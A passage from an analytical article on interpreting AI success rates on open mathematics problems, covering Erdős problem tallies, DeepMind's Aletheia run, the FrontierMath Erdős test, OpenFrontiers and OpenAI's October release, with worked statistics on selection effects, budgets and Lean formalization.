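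The 57 entries include partial, incorrect and unverified results as well as full solutions, so even 57 isn't a count of solved problems. The number can also fall if somebody finds an old paper with a comparable result, because the entry then moves from "standalone" to "alongside literature". *From Solvers to Research* warns against reading the counts as a measure of success, because inclusion is selective and the page doesn't give the number of problems attempted.

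The categories also differ in how hard the problems are. In January 2026 Tao saw a tradeoff between the level of AI involvement and the difficulty or novelty of the solution. Fully autonomous solutions tended to be short and to follow a standard technique. The solutions with the least AI involvement were difficult research papers that humans had produced by mostly traditional means, with AI helping to write code or find references. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, Tao attributes part of this pattern to selection, because autonomous AI can be run on hundreds of obscure problems, many of which have straightforward solutions.

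### From 700 problems to five new solutions

Google DeepMind's run of its Aletheia agent on 700 open problems is one of the few cases in which the testers also reported the failures. An AI verifier first discarded answers that looked wrong, and human experts then graded the rest for correctness and novelty (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*).

| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage | Share of all 700 |
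|---|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | – | 100% |
| The AI verifier judged the answer possibly correct | 212 | 30% | 30% |
| Experts could grade the answer | 200 | 94% | 29% |
| The answer was technically correct | 63 | 32% | 9.0% |
| The answer addressed the intended question | 13 | 21% | 1.9% |
| The solution appeared to be new | 5 | 38% | 0.7% |

A press release could give this run's success rate as 9%, 1.9% or 0.7%, depending on what counts as a success.

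The automatic verifier that made the first cut could have removed some correct answers. If 1% of the 488 discarded answers were correct and addressed the intended question, the count of 13 would rise to about 18. The verifier also passed many wrong answers, including 137 of the 200 that were graded (69%). A count based on the verifier alone would have been 212.

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 addressed a different question from the one Erdős meant. This is the ordinary-language version of misformalization. Erdős often left out conditions that specialists would assume, and a literal reading can make a problem trivial. A Lean statement would have ruled out such readings only if its writer had noticed the missing condition.

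The last reduction in the count depends on which earlier solutions people find in the literature. Feng and colleagues revised their paper within a week of posting it because one solution, to #935, turned out to be a rediscovery, which left five new solutions. By August, Quanta Magazine was describing the result as four new solutions and nine old ones. Some of the new results settle only part of a problem.

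Which rate to use depends on the question. All 13 results were useful to Bloom, who wants the site's labels to be right, but the rate at which the agent produces new mathematics is 0.7% or a little less. Experts had to grade 200 answers to find five new solutions, or 40 answers for each one.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the 13 problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. The run can't show whether the same is true of the other 687.

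### Tao's estimate from January 2026

Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database that records both successful and failed attempts by language models on the Erdős problems. In a post on 17 January 2026, Tao (2026) used it to estimate the true success rate at "a percentage point or two". With more than 600 problems open at the time, that rate corresponds to roughly 6 to 12 solutions. Tao called this impressively large, but said the solved problems were overwhelmingly at the easy end and the median Erdős problem was not yet within reach. That month he called GPT-5.2 Pro's solution of #281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

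The DeepMind study's rates of 0.7% and 1.9% are close to Tao's estimate of the success rate, which makes both the study and the estimate more believable. But the study's rates are for the models of early 2026. Four months later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of Erdős's best-known problems.

### The tally in October 2026

On 17 October 2026 the database contained 1,221 problems, of which 576 (47%) were resolved. Willems tracks its changes since September 2025, when 36% were resolved. The number of unresolved problems hardly changed over this period:

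| Change | Problems |
|---|---|
| Unresolved in September 2025 | 640 |
| New problems added as unresolved | +176 |
| Existing problems marked resolved | −177 |
| Problems that lost their resolved status | +6 |
| Unresolved on 17 October 2026 | 645 |

So people can truthfully say either that 177 problems moved to "resolved" in about 13 months or that there are five more unresolved problems than before. Bloom and others also added 54 problems that already had a solution, which raised the resolved total without any new solutions.

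Quanta Magazine earlier counted 111 status changes over 20 months, or between 5 and 6 a month. The average since then has been about 13 a month. AI solutions don't account for all of this increase. Bloom added a comment section in August 2025, which let strangers work on problems together, and many of the later changes came from old papers. October 2025, the month of the GPT-5 literature finds, is tied for the most changes, with 28. Willems also points out that the dates are those of database updates and that the data don't include which model, if any, helped.

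The tally also lags behind the actual solutions. The database recorded one newly resolved problem between 9 September and 17 October, and none in October. Yet of the 68 problems Bloom selected, Epoch AI lists 17 as solved, and OpenAI's release in early October solved many of those. Five entries, which may include some of the same problems, had a Lean solution on record but were still marked unresolved. Somebody has to review each solution before changing the status, and some of the people best able to do so are less involved now. Tao has stepped away from the Erdős community to focus on other work, and Alon, who solved dozens of these problems over several decades, has stopped trying to solve more.

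### Obscure problems and famous ones

Bloom has criticized the use of the full list as a benchmark, partly because the problems vary hugely in difficulty, importance and how much effort people had already put into them. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the problems AI solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the website made them popular, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

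But Adamczewski and Bloom single out #90, #146 and #183 as famous problems in their fields, each with many papers and partial results, and they call the AI solutions a watershed. Problem #90 is the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. It asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, and most mathematicians agreed. OpenAI's model found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows by using tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* and he had been asked for a quick opinion, he would have recommended accepting it.

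A tally counts #90 the same as a forgotten question solved by a textbook method. Bloom estimates that before the test on the 68 selected conjectures, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of that caliber. Even five would be less than a tenth of the 57 problems in the wiki's "standalone" category. The 57 might matter to someone interested in routine problem-solving, but the three to five are more relevant to whether AI can do important mathematics.

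### Why better models can have lower solve rates

Bloom hoped from the start that modern techniques would clear away the more obscure problems and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones. If this happens, the solve rate on the remaining problems can fall even as models improve.

Suppose a list has 600 open problems, of which 60 are easy, 240 are medium and 300 are hard. Three models try it in turn, and people remove each solved problem before the next model starts. Each model can solve everything that the previous one could, plus some harder problems:

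- The first model can solve all 60 easy problems and nothing else.
- The second can also solve 24 of the medium problems.
- The third can solve 36 of the medium problems and 3 of the hard ones.

| Model | Score it would get on the original 600 | Problems left when it starts | New solutions | Solve rate on what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 (10.0%) | 600 | 60 | 10.0% |
| Second | 84 (14.0%) | 540 | 24 | 4.4% |
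| Third | 99 (16.5%) | 516 | 15 | 2.9% |

The third model is the best of the three and the only one that can solve a hard problem, but it has the lowest solve rate and the fewest new solutions. Its improvement is visible only in its score on the original list.

Adding problems has the opposite effect. Suppose Bloom adds 100 problems before the third model starts, and 20 of them are easy. The third model now solves 35 of 616, or 5.7%, which is higher than the second model's rate only because of the new easy problems. On the real list, 176 unresolved problems were added in about 13 months, and nobody knows how many were easy.

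The database recorded 41 newly resolved problems in April and May 2026 but only 20 from June through August. Easy problems may be running out, but volunteers may also have lost interest, or reviewers may have fallen behind. The tally doesn't record how many problems people tried each month, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

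## Reading the problems that stay unsolved

After OpenAI's October release, more than 3,600 of the roughly 4,000 problems its model had tried were still unsolved. These were not necessarily the harder ones. You can't tell from a single solve rate whether the model would fail on them again, and attempts also fail for reasons that have little to do with mathematics.

### Two worlds with the same solve rate

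Leech and colleagues report that the model solved 372 of the 4,000 problems. Suppose for simplicity that it attempted each problem once, so its solve rate was 9.3%. This rate could arise in very different ways. The model might have had a 9.3% chance of solving each problem, or it might have been certain to solve 372 of them and had no chance on the other 3,628.

If the model has a 9.3% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt, ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.907¹⁰, or about 38%, so it solves about 62% of the problems. If it instead always solves the same 9.3% of the problems and never the others, it still solves 9.3% after ten attempts.

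| Problems solved | Lottery world | Fixed world |
|---|---|---|
| In one attempt at all 4,000 | 372 | 372 |
| In a second attempt at the 372 solved problems | About 35 | 372 |
| In a second attempt at the 3,628 unsolved problems | About 337 | 0 |
| In at least one of ten attempts at all 4,000 | About 2,490 | 372 |

Testers can tell these two worlds apart by rerunning only some of the solved problems. If they rerun 50, they should see about 5 successes in the lottery world and 50 in the fixed one.

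Most real problem sets are probably somewhere in between. For example, half of the problems could be impossible for the model while the other half each have an 18.6% chance. The first run would again give 9.3%, but ten attempts would give about 44%. Two runs on the full set are enough to estimate how much the chances vary from problem to problem:

variance of the chances ≈ (share of problems solved in both runs) − (solve rate)²

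In the lottery world, the model solves 0.86% of the problems twice, which equals 0.093², so the variance is zero. In the fixed world, it solves 9.3% of them twice, which gives the largest possible variance at this solve rate.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes an experiment of this kind on problems with known answers. GPT-5 took the test 32 times, and the share of problems it had solved at least once seemed to level off below 50%. Including other models' runs raised the share to 57%. Epoch AI guessed that all of these models together would solve less than 70% of the problems, no matter how many times they were run.

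A later model, Claude Fable 5, got past that limit. It reached 87% on the three lower tiers and 88% on the hardest one in a revised version of the test, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. So problems that a model never solves in repeated attempts may be out of reach only for that model with that setup.

### Bloom's 68 conjectures

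FrontierMath Erdős is a good test for studying failures because the testers chose the problems in advance, published the budget and later repeated many of the attempts. Bloom selected the problems from the 652 that were open on his website in August 2026. Each had to be a problem whose answer many people in the field cared about, and whose solution would be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a human had produced it. He had no target number of problems and set no upper limit on difficulty. Where Erdős's wording allowed several questions, he picked the one that best captured the spirit of the problem, which was usually the hardest.

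Some of the conjectures are easy to state. One is that for every whole number *n* above 2, the fraction 4/*n* is the sum of three different fractions with numerator 1. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Another concerns powerful numbers, which are divisible by the square of each of their prime factors. The numbers 8 and 9 are both powerful, and the conjecture is that no three consecutive whole numbers are all powerful.

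Adamczewski and Bloom call the selection "very personal and subjective" and expect other mathematicians would have made different lists. They took 50 of the 68 formal statements from Formal Conjectures. An AI pipeline translated the other 18, and Bloom compared each translation with the original problem.

Five models each made one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 resolved none.

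One of the two solutions is a proof of #126, which concerns the primes that divide at least one sum of two different numbers in a set of *n* positive whole numbers. For {1, 2, 3}, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán had shown that the number of these primes is at least a constant times log *n*, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster than log *n*. GPT-6 Astra proved that it is at least a constant times √*n*. When *n* is a million, log *n* is about 14 and √*n* is 1,000.

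The other solution, to #74, disproves a conjecture about infinite networks that are almost two-colorable. In any piece of such a network with *n* points, you can delete a few edges and then color the points with two colors so that no remaining edge joins two points of the same color. The number of deletions may grow with *n*, but only very slowly. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that, however slowly this number grows, some such network still needs infinitely many colors. GPT-6 Astra showed that three colors are enough if the growth is slow enough.

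In the same run, GPT-6 Astra also disproved #1, Erdős's 1931 conjecture about sets with different sums. Adamczewski and Bloom had underestimated OpenAI's prices, and when they corrected for this they excluded the result because it had really cost $405. The same mistake affects their estimate that the run cost roughly $20,000, which is about what 66 failures at $300 would cost. The attempts that reached the recorded limit really cost between $545 and $572 each, so if 65 attempts reached it, the run cost between $36,000 and $38,000.

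### From six out of six to one out of three

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and some changes to the agent. Together with the official run, these attempts resolved five conjectures and cost more than $220,000.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
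| #126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| #1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| #548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| #571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 had between two and five completed attempts each. These 172 attempts all failed.

The results look nothing like what we would expect if every attempt had the same chance of success. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of about 200 attempts, or 7%. If every attempt had a 7% chance, the probability of six successes in six attempts on a particular conjecture would be about one in eight million. But the choice of conjecture didn't fully determine the outcome either, since the model solved three of the conjectures on some attempts and not on others. Luck and the different budgets may each explain part of this variation.

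A low success frequency doesn't necessarily mean the proof is long or deep. GPT-6 Astra solved #548 and #571 equally often. Bloom considers the proof of #571 the most difficult of the five, whereas the proof of #548 is "surprisingly short and elegant".

Problem #548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962. It concerns trees, which are connected networks without loops. The conjecture is that a network of *n* points with more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* points, for any *k* up to *n*. The case *k* = 3 is easy, because if there are more than *n*/2 edges, two of them must share a point, and those two form the only tree with three points.

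GPT-6 Astra's proof adds up the number of edges at the first point over every possible ordering of the *n* points. If the network has *m* edges, this total is exactly 2*m*(*n* − 1)!. An inductive argument shows that the total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*! if the network lacks some tree with *k* points. Together these give *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2, so a network with more edges than that contains every tree with *k* points. Mathematicians had missed this argument for over sixty years, and the model found it in one attempt out of three.

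By late October, the benchmark page for Adamczewski and Bloom's test listed 17 conjectures as solved, including the five in the table. People and other AI systems had therefore solved 12 of the 63 that GPT-6 Astra had never resolved. These 12 were clearly solvable, but many of the 17 solutions came from OpenAI's internal model, which didn't have to work within a $300 budget.

### What a score of zero shows

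Four of the five models scored 0%, but their chance of solving a given conjecture may have been above zero. If a model has the same chance *p* of solving each of the 68 conjectures and its attempts are independent, it fails on all of them with probability (1 − *p*)⁶⁸. With *p* = 1%, that probability is about 50%.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a model would score zero only 5% of the time:

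(1 − *p*)⁶⁸ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/68) ≈ 4.3%

For a quick estimate, divide 3 by the number of attempts. Here 3/68 is 4.4%.

The conjectures aren't equally hard, but the bound still holds for the model's average chance across the 68. For a given average, a model is most likely to score zero when all its chances are equal. For example, a model that always solves three of the conjectures and never solves the rest has an average chance of 4.4% but would never score zero.

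The bound applies separately to each of the four models that scored zero. It covers single attempts at these 68 conjectures using this agent, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and a requirement that the proof be in Lean. It doesn't show what the same models would do with $1,000, or how often they would find a correct proof in ordinary language. The benchmark page shows error bars of one standard error, which can be misleading for these models because the usual formula, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/68), gives a score of 0% an error bar of zero length.

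The usual formula also works badly for GPT-6 Astra's 2 of 68. It gives a 95% interval of 3% plus or minus 4 points, which includes negative solve rates. An exact method gives an interval from 0.4% to 10.2%. The upper limit is the solve rate at which two or fewer successes would happen 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which two or more would.

This interval is probably too wide for predicting a second run on the same conjectures. GPT-6 Astra solved #74 and #126 every time for less than $300, so a second run would most likely resolve at least those two. The interval is more relevant to how the model would do on other conjectures of this kind, but only as a rough guide, because Bloom didn't choose the 68 at random.

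Two solves against zero is also weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better than any one of the other models. If two models are equally good, each conjecture that only one of them solves is like a coin toss, and Astra would win both tosses a quarter of the time. The repeated attempts are much stronger evidence. On #74 and #126, Astra succeeded in all eight of its additional attempts, while the other four models failed in all eight of theirs. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, all eight successes would have been Astra's about once in 13,000 times.

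### Why the 172 failures are less informative

The 172 failures seem to give a tighter bound on GPT-6 Astra's chances with the other conjectures. If the attempts are independent, the same formula gives 1 − 0.05^(1/172), or about 1.7%. This would be a bound on the average chance across the 56 conjectures, weighted by number of attempts, for the mix of budgets and agent settings the testers used.

However, these 56 conjectures are in the group only because every attempt at them failed. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 conjectures on any one attempt, and makes three attempts at each. It will fail all three times on about 73 of them. Someone who looked only at those 73 would see 219 failures and no successes, and would calculate an upper bound of 1.4%, although the true chance is 10%.

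It is fairer to use the official run to choose the group and count only later attempts. The 172 attempts apparently include one official attempt per conjecture, which leaves 116 later ones. GPT-6 Astra also failed on #548 and #571 in the official run, then apparently solved each in one of two later attempts. Adding these gives 2 successes in 120 later attempts, or 1.7%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 5.9%. So 1.7% is closer to a best estimate than to an upper bound.

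Generalizing to other conjectures is riskier still, because the relevant sample size is the 56 conjectures, and repeated attempts don't increase it. Suppose GPT-6 Astra would solve 5% of all conjectures like these on every attempt and could never solve the rest. A random sample of 56 would contain no solvable ones about 6% of the time, and all 172 attempts at that sample would then fail.

### Six reasons for a failed attempt

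A conjecture can stay unsolved for at least six reasons, and each calls for a different check.

| Reason | How testers can check |
|---|---|
| The model can't find the argument | Ask an expert to read what the model tried, then make more attempts |
| The budget is too small | Repeat the attempt with a larger budget |
| The agent stops early | Compare the time it used with the limit, then resume the session |
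| The model has an argument but can't write it in Lean | Ask for a proof in ordinary language and have experts grade it |
| The formal statement is faulty | Ask a specialist to compare it with the original problem |
| The axioms allow neither a proof nor a disproof | No general test exists, though mathematicians can sometimes prove this |

Several of these reasons can apply to the same attempt. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all the unsuccessful attempts on the Erdős test ran out of budget, which rules out the agent giving up with money left as a reason. Budget was certainly a factor for #548 and #571, whose proofs cost $363 and $617.

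Formalization may explain many of the other failures. OpenAI's solution to #90, on unit distances, took 18 pages in ordinary language. The Lean version has 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relies on a deep result that wasn't in Lean's library. If a model had found the same proof during an Erdős attempt, formalizing it would almost certainly have exhausted the attempt's budget.

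Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, estimates that finding a solution cost about $110 on average for nine problems with usable data, and that writing a proof in Lean cost about $940 on average for 49 problems. These estimates are very uncertain because AI companies publish little about their computing, and the two averages cover different sets of problems. Still, they suggest that $300 may often be enough to find a proof but too little to formalize it.

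If so, the Erdős test favors conjectures with elementary proofs. The official solutions to #74 and #126 are consistent with this, since both use elementary arguments and the proofs of #126 are reasonably short. A conjecture with an equally easy proof that uses more advanced theorems could have remained unsolved.

Faulty statements are a smaller worry here, because Bloom reviewed the new translations. Epoch AI still warned that they might contain errors and said it was looking for more expert reviewers. If an error made a statement too strong, repeated failures would look like evidence that the problem is mathematically deep.

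Adamczewski and Bloom note that the answer to the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which is about coloring the plane, may be independent of the standard axioms. If so, at least two of the test's three conjectures about the problem would have neither a proof nor a disproof, and no model could get a perfect score.

A model can also make real progress on a problem without getting credit for it on the test. For example, it might prove that an Erdős conjecture implies the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1. Mathematicians would often regard this as the most anyone could expect to prove about the Erdős conjecture for now, because proving the conjecture itself would also prove Collatz.

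### OpenFrontiers and agents that give up

Testers can rule out some causes by including problems that somebody has already solved. For *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected 110 mathematical problems that people or AI systems solved during 2026 and 90 that were still open. They tested seven models on 40 of the solved problems and 10 of the open ones.

The 40 solved problems, which all had a known answer, serve as a control. For 34 of them, the researchers had a complete Lean proof of the statement they gave to the models. The other six had a finite object, such as a counterexample, that a computer could check exactly.

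In the main test, the models had no web access and had to submit a Lean proof within three hours. The researchers ran it in two ways. In the first, each agent could stop whenever it chose. In the second, if an agent stopped early, they resumed the session, told it how much time remained and suggested concrete work to try. They ended a session if the agent went 20 rounds in a row without using a tool.

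| Model | Median time before the agent stopped | Solved of 40, agent free to stop | Solved of 40, session resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 minutes | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.1 minutes | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.7 minutes | 0 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 30 minutes | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22 minutes | 3 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 90 minutes | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 180 minutes | 0 | 0 |

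The three models that stopped within minutes gained the most from the extra prompting. GPT-6.1 Sol went from 2 solves to 7 with the same problems and time limit. Each version had only one attempt per problem, so some of the changes are probably luck, such as GLM-5.3's drop from 2 solves to 0.

Even in the second version, not every model used the full three hours. GPT-6.1 Sol's median attempt lasted all 180 minutes, but Claude Sonnet 5.5's still lasted only 5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 stalled in 41 of its 50 resumed sessions, mostly repeating that it could make no progress, so its unsolved problems show little about what it could do in three hours.

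GPT-6.1 Sol's failure on an open problem is weak evidence that the problem is especially hard, because the model also failed on 33 of 40 problems with known solutions. No model solved any of the ten open problems without web access. But if GPT-6.1 Sol had a 17.5% chance of solving each one, matching its success rate on the problems with known solutions, it would still fail on all ten about 15% of the time.

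With unrestricted web access, the best model solved 27 of the 40 problems. In 167 of the 181 successful attempts across all models, the agent had opened a page with a known solution. On Erdős problem #152, all 28 attempts without access to the solution failed, but 11 of 14 succeeded with the open web, where a Lean proof was available. The models could evidently write an acceptable submission once they had the argument, so the obstacle in the earlier attempts was finding the argument and formalizing it on their own.

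Solved problems are an imperfect control because they may be easier than the open ones, and a model may have learned their solutions in training. An OpenAI model had supplied the key mathematics for 21 of the 40, so Yao and colleagues also report a score that excludes problems whose solutions came from the model's own developer or appeared before its training data ended. By this measure, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 4 of 15 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 3 of 30.

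First Proof reduces the second problem by using unpublished solutions. In its third round, each of the ten problems had a known solution of at most 12 pages, and each was solved by at least one AI system. GPT-6 Astra's three failures therefore can't be due to a missing answer, and they can't be due to Lean because the proofs were in ordinary language. Running the model on all ten problems cost $36, while ProofCouncil, which calls the same model many times, cost $1,888 and solved two more. A larger budget or a better way of using the model evidently helped.

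### Guessing difficulty in advance

To find out whether the unsolved problems are harder than the solved ones, testers need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the results. Otherwise they call a problem hard because the model failed on it, then cite its hardness to explain the failure. The usual proxies are expert ratings, the problem's age, prizes and citations.

Expert ratings can account for how hard people have already tried to solve a problem, which matters for judging a solution. When AI systems began to solve Erdős problems, Epoch AI found the results hard to interpret, partly because it was unclear how much effort mathematicians had already made. But many ratings measure importance instead. For example, the tiers in Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems reflect mathematicians' opinions about how significant a solution would be. Importance doesn't reliably indicate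 difficulty, since an important problem may have an easy solution that everyone overlooked, and an unimportant one may be extremely hard.

OpenFrontiers' curators rated each problem's importance from 1 to 5, and these ratings at first appear to predict success well. In the attempts without access to published solutions, 44 of the models' 53 solves were on three problems rated 3. The models solved only one of the 21 problems rated 5, and only once.

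However, the selection rules may have produced this pattern. A solved problem with a score of 3 could enter the set only if a human had solved it recently, and all three such problems have short constructions as solutions. The models may have solved them because the solutions were short, not because the problems were less important. Yao and colleagues caution that the scores aren't predictions of what a model will solve.

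Measuring a problem's age requires a known date, and Yao and colleagues had one for only 28% of the 12,151 records in their wider collection. Age also includes years in which nobody worked on the problem. Problem #1 is probably the oldest of Erdős's open questions, and GPT-6 Astra disproved it in two of four attempts, while dozens of younger conjectures on the same list remained unsolved after every attempt.

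Prizes carry more information, because Erdős set the amounts according to how important or difficult a problem seemed to him. But the amounts don't separate importance from difficulty, and they reflect one person's judgment at the time. Erdős died in 1996, so his prizes can't take later progress into account. Bloom evidently didn't treat them as decisive, since the 68 conjectures include many with large prizes and many with none, and he left out some open problems with large prizes.

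Citations show how much attention a problem gets. Binder ranked open problems by how often they appear in the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers, and then looked at which ones people or AI systems had resolved in the six months to December 2026:

| Rank by number of mentions | Resolved since May 2026 | Annual rate per problem since May 2026 | Annual rate per problem, 1975–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
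| 1–10 | 5 | 95% | 1.0% |
| 11–30 | 4 | 38% | 1.0% |
| 31–100 | 23 | 62% | 1.1% |
| 101–300 | 63 | 60% | 1.3% |

The AI solve rate is highest at the top of the table, where it should be lowest if frequently mentioned problems were harder for AI, although five problems are too few to establish a trend. In the preceding fifty years, human mathematicians solved problems at nearly the same rate at every rank. Within the top 300, the number of mentions therefore seems to be a poor guide to difficulty.

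This doesn't show that famous problems are as easy as obscure ones, because all 300 are well known. AI companies may also have put more effort into the most famous problems. Binder estimates that solving the Navier–Stokes problem cost $2.7 million, compared with an average of $110 for more ordinary results. With equal budgets, solve rates might be lower for the more famous problems. Famous problems also have more published partial results, which may give a model more to build on.

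Testers can check any of these proxies by recording it for every problem before the run and then comparing solve rates, for example between problems that experts rated easy and those they rated hard. The Erdős test, with two solves among 68 conjectures, is too small to reveal a trend. A run with 372 solves would be large enough, but the testers would need ratings for the thousands of unsolved problems as well as the solved ones.

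## OpenAI's 372 results from about 4,000 problems, read step by step

OpenAI's October release consists of 722 papers by an unreleased model, which the company sorted into 372 groups. Dividing those 372 groups by the roughly 4,000 problems attempted gives a solve rate of 9.3%. The rate falls to 5.9% if only full solutions count, and to 3.9% if every result needs a complete Lean proof. Readers can't learn much about the model from any of these rates unless they also know how OpenAI chose the problems and how long the model worked on the ones it failed to solve.

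### Ten results and a cost of $2,000

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of the model it later sold as GPT-6 Astra, but didn't say how many problems the model had tried. It called the ten "a selection", so the model may have solved other problems that OpenAI left out.

OpenAI announced a cost of roughly $2,000 for "the total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems". This most naturally means the cost of all ten problems together, or about $200 each, though Willison took it as the maximum for each problem. The figure covers only the search for solutions. People then used the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model formalized them in Lean, both at extra cost.

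OpenAI also calculated the $2,000 figure using the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. GPT-6 Astra later cost about twice as much per token, so the same work would cost customers about $4,000.

The only available count of problems attempted for the August results is a rumor. On 2 September, Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a second-hand claim that the OpenAI team had tried roughly 500 problems to get its ten solutions. That would be a solve rate of 2%, or higher if the ten were chosen from a longer list of successes. The post cites only talk among mathematicians in San Francisco, so the figure is too unreliable to compare with October's.

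Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, said that the public version of Claude Fable had reproduced roughly half of the ten results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt, no internet access and no human help, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. If so, the ten results are weaker evidence that Astra was far ahead of other models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, likewise wrote that it was unclear how big a jump Astra was over Fable and Sol. But Alpöge's test doesn't give a solve rate for Fable on open problems, because Astra had already solved all ten problems.

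### The 45% rate

By late September, OpenAI had announced that it had many more results but had given no details. The advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study asked mathematicians how a company in this position should release its work. It received more than 600 replies and used them to write the recommendations it published on 29 September.

Leech and colleagues mention a 45% solve rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, citing a social media post by the mathematician Elliot Glazer. They call October's 9.3% impressive but lower. Without knowing which problems the 45% was measured on, nobody can tell whether the model did worse in October or faced harder problems.

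The two rates could describe the same work. If the earlier problems were among the 4,000 and their solutions among the 372, the earlier set had at most 372/0.45, or about 827 problems. If it had 300, the model would have solved 135 of them, and the other 237 results would have come from the remaining 3,700 problems, a rate of 6.4%. The overall 9.3% would then be an average over two sets with very different solve rates.

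### What one of the 372 is

Reports of the October release differ on what the number 372 counts. TechSpot describes 372 groups of results, while Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes progress on 372 problems. The difference matters because the denominator, about 4,000, is a count of problems, and the numerator should count the same thing.

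In *OpenAI Math Collection*, Fortnow (2026) calls the groups "families" and lists many of them by field. The 40 families in theoretical computer science contain 73 papers, and the 37 in combinatorics contain 50. The whole release averages 1.9 papers per family. Dividing 722 papers by about 4,000 problems would give about 18%, but would count some problems several times.

Some groups cover more than one question, such as "The Courtade–Kumar and Hellinger conjectures". If OpenAI gave the model these two conjectures as separate problems, the group represents two solves. If a fifth of the 372 groups each covered two attempted problems, the model would have solved about 446 problems, or 11.2% of the roughly 4,000 attempted.

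The number of solved problems could also be lower than 372. While working on one problem, a model may have proved a second result that deserves its own paper, and OpenAI could have put that result in a separate group. To settle this, OpenAI would have to match each group to the problem or problems it gave the model.

A group may also settle one question and leave a closely related one open. One combinatorics group is about the Hadwiger–Nelson problem on coloring the plane, whose answer was known to be 5, 6 or 7. OpenAI's model proved that five colors aren't enough, so the answer is 6 or 7. On the Erdős test, this would earn a point for disproving the conjecture that the answer is 5, but it would be partial progress if the question had been the exact number of colors.

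The most celebrated result in the release, which concerns the zeta function, has the same ambiguity. The zeros of this function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros still in question lie in the strip of complex numbers with real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all have real part 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region along the edge of the strip, and that region narrows as the imaginary part grows.

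In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about the middle of the strip, so this also rules out real parts below 1/8. The two excluded bands make up a quarter of the strip. The paper's title is "The Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis", the name of the weaker conjecture that some band of fixed width is free of zeros. The paper is a full solution to that conjecture and partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis.

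### Rates from 9.3% down to 3.9%

According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI reports full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. The remaining 10% or so may include improved bounds, since OpenAI describes all the results as resolving open problems or making substantial progress on them. One group, for instance, proves that the number of steps needed to multiply two large *n* × *n* tables of numbers grows no faster than about *n*^(9/4). Many experts suspect the true exponent is 2.

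By 10 October, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. These shares give several possible solve rates:

| What counts as a solve | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any group of results | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | About 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| Any result with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 3.9% |
| A full solution with a complete Lean proof | Between 18 and 156 | 0.5% to 3.9% |

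The last row is a range because a special case can have a Lean proof too. The number of full solutions with a Lean proof could be as high as 156, if every Lean proof is of a full solution, or as low as about 18, if the roughly 138 other results all have one. If Lean proofs are equally common in both groups, about 98 full solutions have one, or 2.5% of the 4,000 problems.

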